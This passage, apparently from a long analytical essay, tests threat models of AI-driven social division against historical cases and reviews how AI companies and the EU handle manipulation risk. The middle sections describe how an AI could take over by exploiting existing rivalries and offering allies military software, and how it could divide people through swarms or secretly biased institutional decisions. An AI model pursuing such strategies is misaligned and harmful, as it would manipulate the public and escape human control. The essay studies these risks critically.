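The total includes deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications of real people, but also ads that used AI only in place of stock footage, so it is a poor measure of how much hostility the ads caused. But it means that a foreign operator who wants AI-made attacks on an American party can often share ones that the party's domestic opponents have already paid for.

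## Fitting threat models of AI-enabled destabilization to the evidence

A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, the steps and resources they would need, and how likely the harm is. Writers on AI risk have described three main ways in which AI might break up a society. A state or group could use AI to split it, an AI that seeks power could play people against each other, or many smaller harms could erode trust until a crisis brings the society down. None of the accounts discussed here includes an estimate of how likely its scenario is, but each rests on assumptions about how people come to be divided. We can compare those assumptions with what colonial rulers, foreign sponsors and propagandists achieved.

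### A state or group that uses AI

An AI swarm could map a social network to find its communities, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that an operator could then use tailored false stories to keep those communities apart. A swarm that stayed in a community for years might also change the community's language, symbols and identity. Persistent doubts about courts and election officials might lead people to accept emergency measures, such as postponing an election.

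An AI swarm that kept hostile groups apart would be amplifying an existing division, as the Internet Research Agency tried to do with human staff. Changing a community's identity would come closer to creating a new one. Missionaries did something similar when they devised a script for the Karens, but the Karens also had their own leaders and a colonial government that gave them legislative seats and army posts. An AI swarm could supply stories and slogans, but someone else would have to make belonging to the group worthwhile.

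Swarms could also create fake agreement. This would threaten democracy by misleading voters, but if the agreement seemed to include both parties, it would bring them closer together on that issue.

Harassment may divide people more effectively. A swarm could drive politicians, journalists and academics out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous. If an operator aimed this abuse at people who talk to both sides, the two sides would lose their go-betweens. Boys at Sherif's first camp did much the same when they pelted a peacemaker with apples. But nobody appears to have measured whether harassing go-betweens online makes groups more hostile to each other.

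### An AI that plays people against each other

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small AI could take over the world without godlike technology. Afonso de Albuquerque was a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In Kokotajlo's view, all three men had somewhat better technology than their opponents and more experience of such ventures, and all three relied on local allies. In an AI version, people who followed the advice of AI systems might defeat people who did not, and those systems might end up in charge.

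In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process". The conqueror doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

Readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that European diseases had wrecked American societies and explained the conquests better than technology or cunning did. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his conclusion held at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even if it had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, Cortés would still have beaten an enemy about a thousand times his size instead of ten thousand. This reply assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. A society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of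 command, which would leave it much weaker than the loss of people alone would.

The timing supports Kokotajlo's argument about Mexico, at least on the question of allies. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519 and smallpox arrived in 1520, so disease cannot explain the alliance, though it weakened the Aztecs before the final siege. The timing supports his argument less in Peru, where a European disease may have caused the war of succession that Pizarro exploited.

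Kokotajlo also asks why the conquistadors could "split the locals into factions" rather than the other way around. The Aztecs and Tlaxcala had already been at war for decades, so Cortés is a precedent for exploiting a division, not for creating one. That is not very reassuring, because the modern world has plenty of rivalries between states, companies and parties that an AI could exploit.

An AI would still need something to offer potential allies. Tlaxcala's rulers allied with the Spaniards after seeing them break a line of infantry. Kokotajlo suggests an AI could offer software for drones and missile defence, or better analysis of military intelligence. A government losing a war might well accept such help without asking what the AI wanted in return.

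The analogy has two weak points. Kokotajlo chose conquerors who succeeded, and when a listener asked about failures, he guessed that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. We therefore don't know how often a small force with such advantages wins. He also expects competing AIs, like the quarrelling Spaniards, to coordinate well enough to conquer the world. If they can't, people might be able to play them against each other, for example by rewarding one AI for exposing another.

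### Why threatened groups fail to unite

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, cast people as the divider. They model a series of battles, such as lawsuits, strikes and campaigns for new laws, between a "pro-human movement", which wants to stop AI from replacing workers, and an "AI replacement movement" of companies and their backers.

Suppose the human side has m parts and the AI side has n. The human side wins the conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and the AI side wins once it is m battles ahead. Only one part of each side fights at a time, so a divided side brings less strength to each battle. If the AI side has s times the total strength of the human side, the human side wins each battle with probability

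1 / (1 + k), where k = sm/n

and it wins the whole conflict with probability

q = (1 − kᵐ) / (1 − kᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or m/(m+n) if k is exactly 1. The table gives the human side's chances against two different opponents.

| Parts on the human side | Opponent twice as strong, in 2 parts | Opponent equally strong, in 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 96% |
| 4 | 6% | 97% |

Unity clearly helps the human side against the stronger opponent, but humans do slightly better when divided if they face the weak and scattered one, because they can then survive more defeats. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the opponent is strong enough.

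They then ask whether people would choose to unite. Each member has to pay a cost c now, and any member can veto the plan. If the human side wins, each member gets a benefit b in every later year, but values future years less at a rate r. A member agrees to unite only if

(q₁ − q₀) × b / (eʳ − 1) > c

where q₀ is the chance of winning without more unity and q₁ the chance with it. Suppose that uniting two parts raises the chance from 20% to 33%, as in the table. With r at 0.05, a member would pay up to 2.6 years' worth of the benefit. With r at 0.5, the member would pay only about a fifth of one year's worth.

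In the model, a divider can keep people apart in five ways. It can make them care less about the future, underestimate the harm, expect to gain from the other side's victory, think defeat is certain, or think victory is certain. None of these requires people to hate each other. A lawyer who expects to be safe from AI can get on well with an illustrator whose work it has replaced and still not help with the illustrator's lawsuit.

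These incentives fit several of the historical cases. Tlaxcala's rulers expected to gain from an Aztec defeat, and most leaders of the Flemish movement refused favours from an occupier that might lose the war. Park and Tegmark's own examples are mixed. In one good example of keeping potential allies apart, the packaging industry founded Keep America Beautiful, whose campaigns against litter separated environmentalists who wanted to clean up from those who wanted less packaging. But the two also cite Napoleon's defeat of the Piedmontese and Austrians in 1796–97. He beat those armies separately by moving faster than they did, which has little to do with what people believe about each other.

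Park and Tegmark quote AI executives whose remarks could encourage each of the five attitudes, but they acknowledge that the remarks don't prove an intent to divide anyone. Their names for the two sides also imply that people who welcome AI are mistaken about their interests, though some of those people may be right that they will gain.

### Slow erosion of trust

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused suddenly by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken a society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

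The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and riots begin. People who have learned to distrust each other and their governments cannot cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

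This scenario is more realistic in one respect, because nobody has to plan the division. Britain divided Fiji without meaning to, and European slave merchants damaged trust in Africa while seeking captives. The slave trade also shows that mistrust can last for generations. But that damage took centuries of kidnapping, its estimated effect today is modest, and it reduced trust in relatives as well as in other groups. Propaganda may similarly make people suspicious of everyone without sorting them into hostile camps. General suspicion might be enough for Kasirzadeh's scenario, since it could stop people from cooperating in an emergency.

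One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that they are irreversible, because most governments and economies kept working. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build monitoring systems, but leaves open how to set their thresholds. Without thresholds, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

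### What each means of division requires

The historical cases help to show which steps in these scenarios are plausible. The last column of the table is inference.

| Means | Control it needs | Time it takes | Outcome the evidence supports | Can AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | A government that registers people and attaches consequences to the label | Years to decades | Can harden a boundary or create part of one; counting alone has no clear general effect on civil war | AI can sort people, but only a government can give the label legal force |
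| Privileges | Power to grant seats, posts, courts or land | Years, with effects that can last for decades | Activation or amplification; backlash if the favoured group doesn't want them | No, unless officials hand over the decisions |
| Borders and migration | Control of territory or of who enters it | Years to generations | Migration can create a division; borders can make it easier to activate one | No |
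| Arms and money | Resources, and a local group that can fight | Months to years | Amplification, sometimes to the point of war | Partly, through planning, intelligence and weapons software |
| Messages | An audience | Hours for a provocation, months or years to build trust | Amplification among receptive people; often no effect, sometimes backlash | Yes for the messages, much less for the audience |

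AI is most useful for producing messages, and messages have the weakest record of dividing people. Most outsiders who created divisions ruled the territory where they did it. The evidence reviewed here includes no good precedent for an AI creating a new division within months using only posts and conversations. Sherif's team created a division between groups of boys within two weeks, but only with nearly complete control of the boys' lives.

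However, an AI could combine several means. An AI agent with access to money could hire vandals over the internet, like those who defaced the Holocaust memorial in Paris, and they might never learn who was paying them. This would let it act in the physical world without governing anyone, though the vandals could still be caught or change their minds.

### How much would more volume add?

If AI makes messages cheap, operators can produce many more of them. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. As Appel and colleagues found, posts from deceptive networks made up an average of 0.3% of the political posts that people viewed on Facebook before the 2020 election, counting only people who saw any. That is 3 views in every 1,000, with the other 997 going to other political posts. If the networks' views grow k times and the rest stay the same, their share becomes

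3k / (3k + 997)

Ten times the volume would raise the share to 2.9%, and a hundred times would raise it to 23%. For someone who starts at 3%, as the most exposed 1% of these people did, the share would rise to about 24% with ten times the volume and about 76% with a hundred times.

These figures are based on the assumption that views grow as fast as posts do, but the networks' record in 2020 suggests that they might not. The networks published 81,729 posts on Facebook, but three networks accounted for most of the reach, and eight reached fewer than 1,000 people each. If the operators of those eight had published a hundred times as much to the same few followers, the followers would mostly have lost interest.

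On the other hand, if every post has a small chance of spreading widely, publishing a hundred times as many posts would produce about a hundred times as many successes. But the most successful networks probably also succeeded partly because of marketing skill or an existing audience, and a sudden surge of posts makes a network easier for the platform to find.

The platform's design also affects exposure. In experiments during the same election, people saw less of the networks' content when researchers removed reshared posts from their feeds or showed posts in chronological order. They also spent less time on Facebook, and too few saw the networks' posts for Appel and colleagues to tell whether the changes had any effect beyond that. Still, the results suggest that controlling the feed influences exposure more than writing the posts does.

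### When an AI is no longer an outsider

The East India Company came to Bengal to trade. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the province's taxes, and it became in effect the government. An AI could similarly gain powers that no propagandist has if people let it run their institutions. No study covers such a case, so what follows is inference from human cases.

Control of social media feeds would be a modest step in that direction. Piccardi and colleagues made people slightly colder towards the other party in ten days by moving hostile posts up their feeds. An AI that ranked a whole country's feeds could do this for years using real citizens' posts. An AI that ran personal assistants could also give different groups different accounts of the same event. The eight-week experiment with a secretly persuasive chatbot found very little effect, but people may rely on assistants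 much more heavily in future.

An AI that ran a benefits system would have power closer to that of a colonial government. In Punjab, hundreds of thousands of people changed the caste they declared after the government tied land rights to it. A system that decided who got housing, loans or jobs could make a label just as valuable. An AI used in policing could decide which neighbourhoods officers searched and whose complaints they investigated. Those decisions would give people a real grievance, which is more likely to last than one they read about in a fake post.

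An AI could turn a language difference into a political division by accident. Suppose a benefits system makes more mistakes with claims in a minority language and rejects them twice as often. Speakers of that language would have good reason to organize, and politicians from the majority might defend the system because it favours their voters.

Secrecy would both help and hinder an AI that wanted to divide people. Moroccans could read the Berber decree and protest against it, but people might not notice a pattern across thousands of small decisions that each looked like an individual case. People who don't know that their group is losing out cannot organize as a group. An AI could therefore keep people apart or treat them unequally in secret, but to turn one group against another, it or somebody else would have to make the inequality visible.

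Whether the AI counts as an outsider also depends on who controls it. If a government uses a foreign company's system, that company or its home government might be able to change how the system treats people. If officials in the country using the system can inspect its decisions, overrule them and switch to another supplier, the system has much less power than a colonial governor. The danger grows as those officials lose the ability to do these things or stop using it.

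### Reasons to worry more and less

The strongest reason to worry more about messages is that violence can start from a rare event. Suppose, for illustration, that a staged confrontation like the one in Houston has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious violence. Ten attempts would have about a 1% chance of causing it at least once, and 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance. AI could make it practical to organize 1,000 attempts. The chance per attempt would change as police and the public learned from earlier ones. Still, the risk of violence could be considerable even if the average effect on opinion were zero.

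Most of the measurements also come from rich countries at peace, whereas in the model by Sambanis and colleagues a war is easiest to start where groups are already far apart. Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali and Ethiopia for their paper on Africa partly because both have armed conflict, disputed governments, polarized online publics, politically active diasporas and restricted media. A false report of a massacre could do far more harm there than in Texas, since armed groups might act on it before anyone could check it.

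Nobody has tested a swarm on a real population either, and it might work in ways that older operations could not. For instance, Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda", which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. It seems to be aimed mainly at the software that gathers training data for language models. If chatbots repeat its claims, the operators will reach people through a source those people trust, without having to attract readers to the websites.

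Greater reach does not guarantee an effect. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users that removed political ads from some of their feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or views of the candidates, even though American campaigns could target them precisely and run them openly. But most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, so the experiment provides less evidence about messages that provoke the other side.

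People and companies can also adapt. Schroeder and colleagues expect some users to move to smaller groups or rely more on news outlets they can hold accountable. Platforms would lose money if fake accounts drove users away, so they have a reason to act, though perhaps only as much as it takes to keep people engaged. Domestic politicians already produce much of the misleading material, so a foreign operator's contribution may be small even if AI increases it.

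On balance, the evidence gives more reason to worry about AI-made messages in countries close to violence than in stable ones. In stable countries, AI that makes official decisions could become a more serious risk than AI-made messages, because it could affect people who never read those messages.

### How AI companies and the EU treat manipulation

AI companies now list manipulation among their most serious risks, but have less definite plans for it than for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's main policy on severe risks. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

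By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

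OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. It covers the same four risks and includes influence operations and election interference under manipulation. OpenAI sets out three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It prefers to monitor how people use a model after release rather than test the model beforehand.

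That preference makes some sense, because an influence operation depends on accounts and audiences that a test of the model would not include. But a company can monitor only its own customers, and OpenAI has found that operators usually combine its models with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A riot that followed a false rumour could meet that standard, but ten years of declining trust would not, even if it eventually did more harm, because it isn't a single incident. The definition doesn't exclude other kinds of severe harm, but it includes no comparable measure for them.

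Google does set a capability level for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it in September 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it, also as "exploratory". A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations in a way likely to cause severe harm. Google recommends protecting such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It advises against costlier security, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

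Google DeepMind (2026) describes how the company tests whether a model can manipulate people. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. They then measure changes in attitudes and behaviour. This is a good way to test for manipulation in conversation, but it would not detect the influence of a swarm of AI accounts whose posts are individually no more persuasive than a person's but seem to come from a thousand neighbours.

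Google's reasons for lighter security also depend on the country. Courts, journalists and rival parties may well expose a slow campaign in a stable democracy, but people in a country at war may have only a few hours to find out that a rumour is false. Small, freely available models can already be persuasive, so protecting the best models from theft would not keep persuasive AI away from influence operators.

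Other parts of EU law are more relevant to AI inside institutions. Under the AI Act, systems that decide who gets public benefits are high-risk, as are many of those used by police. Their developers must check the training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which people are rated by their behaviour or personal characteristics and treated worse as a result.
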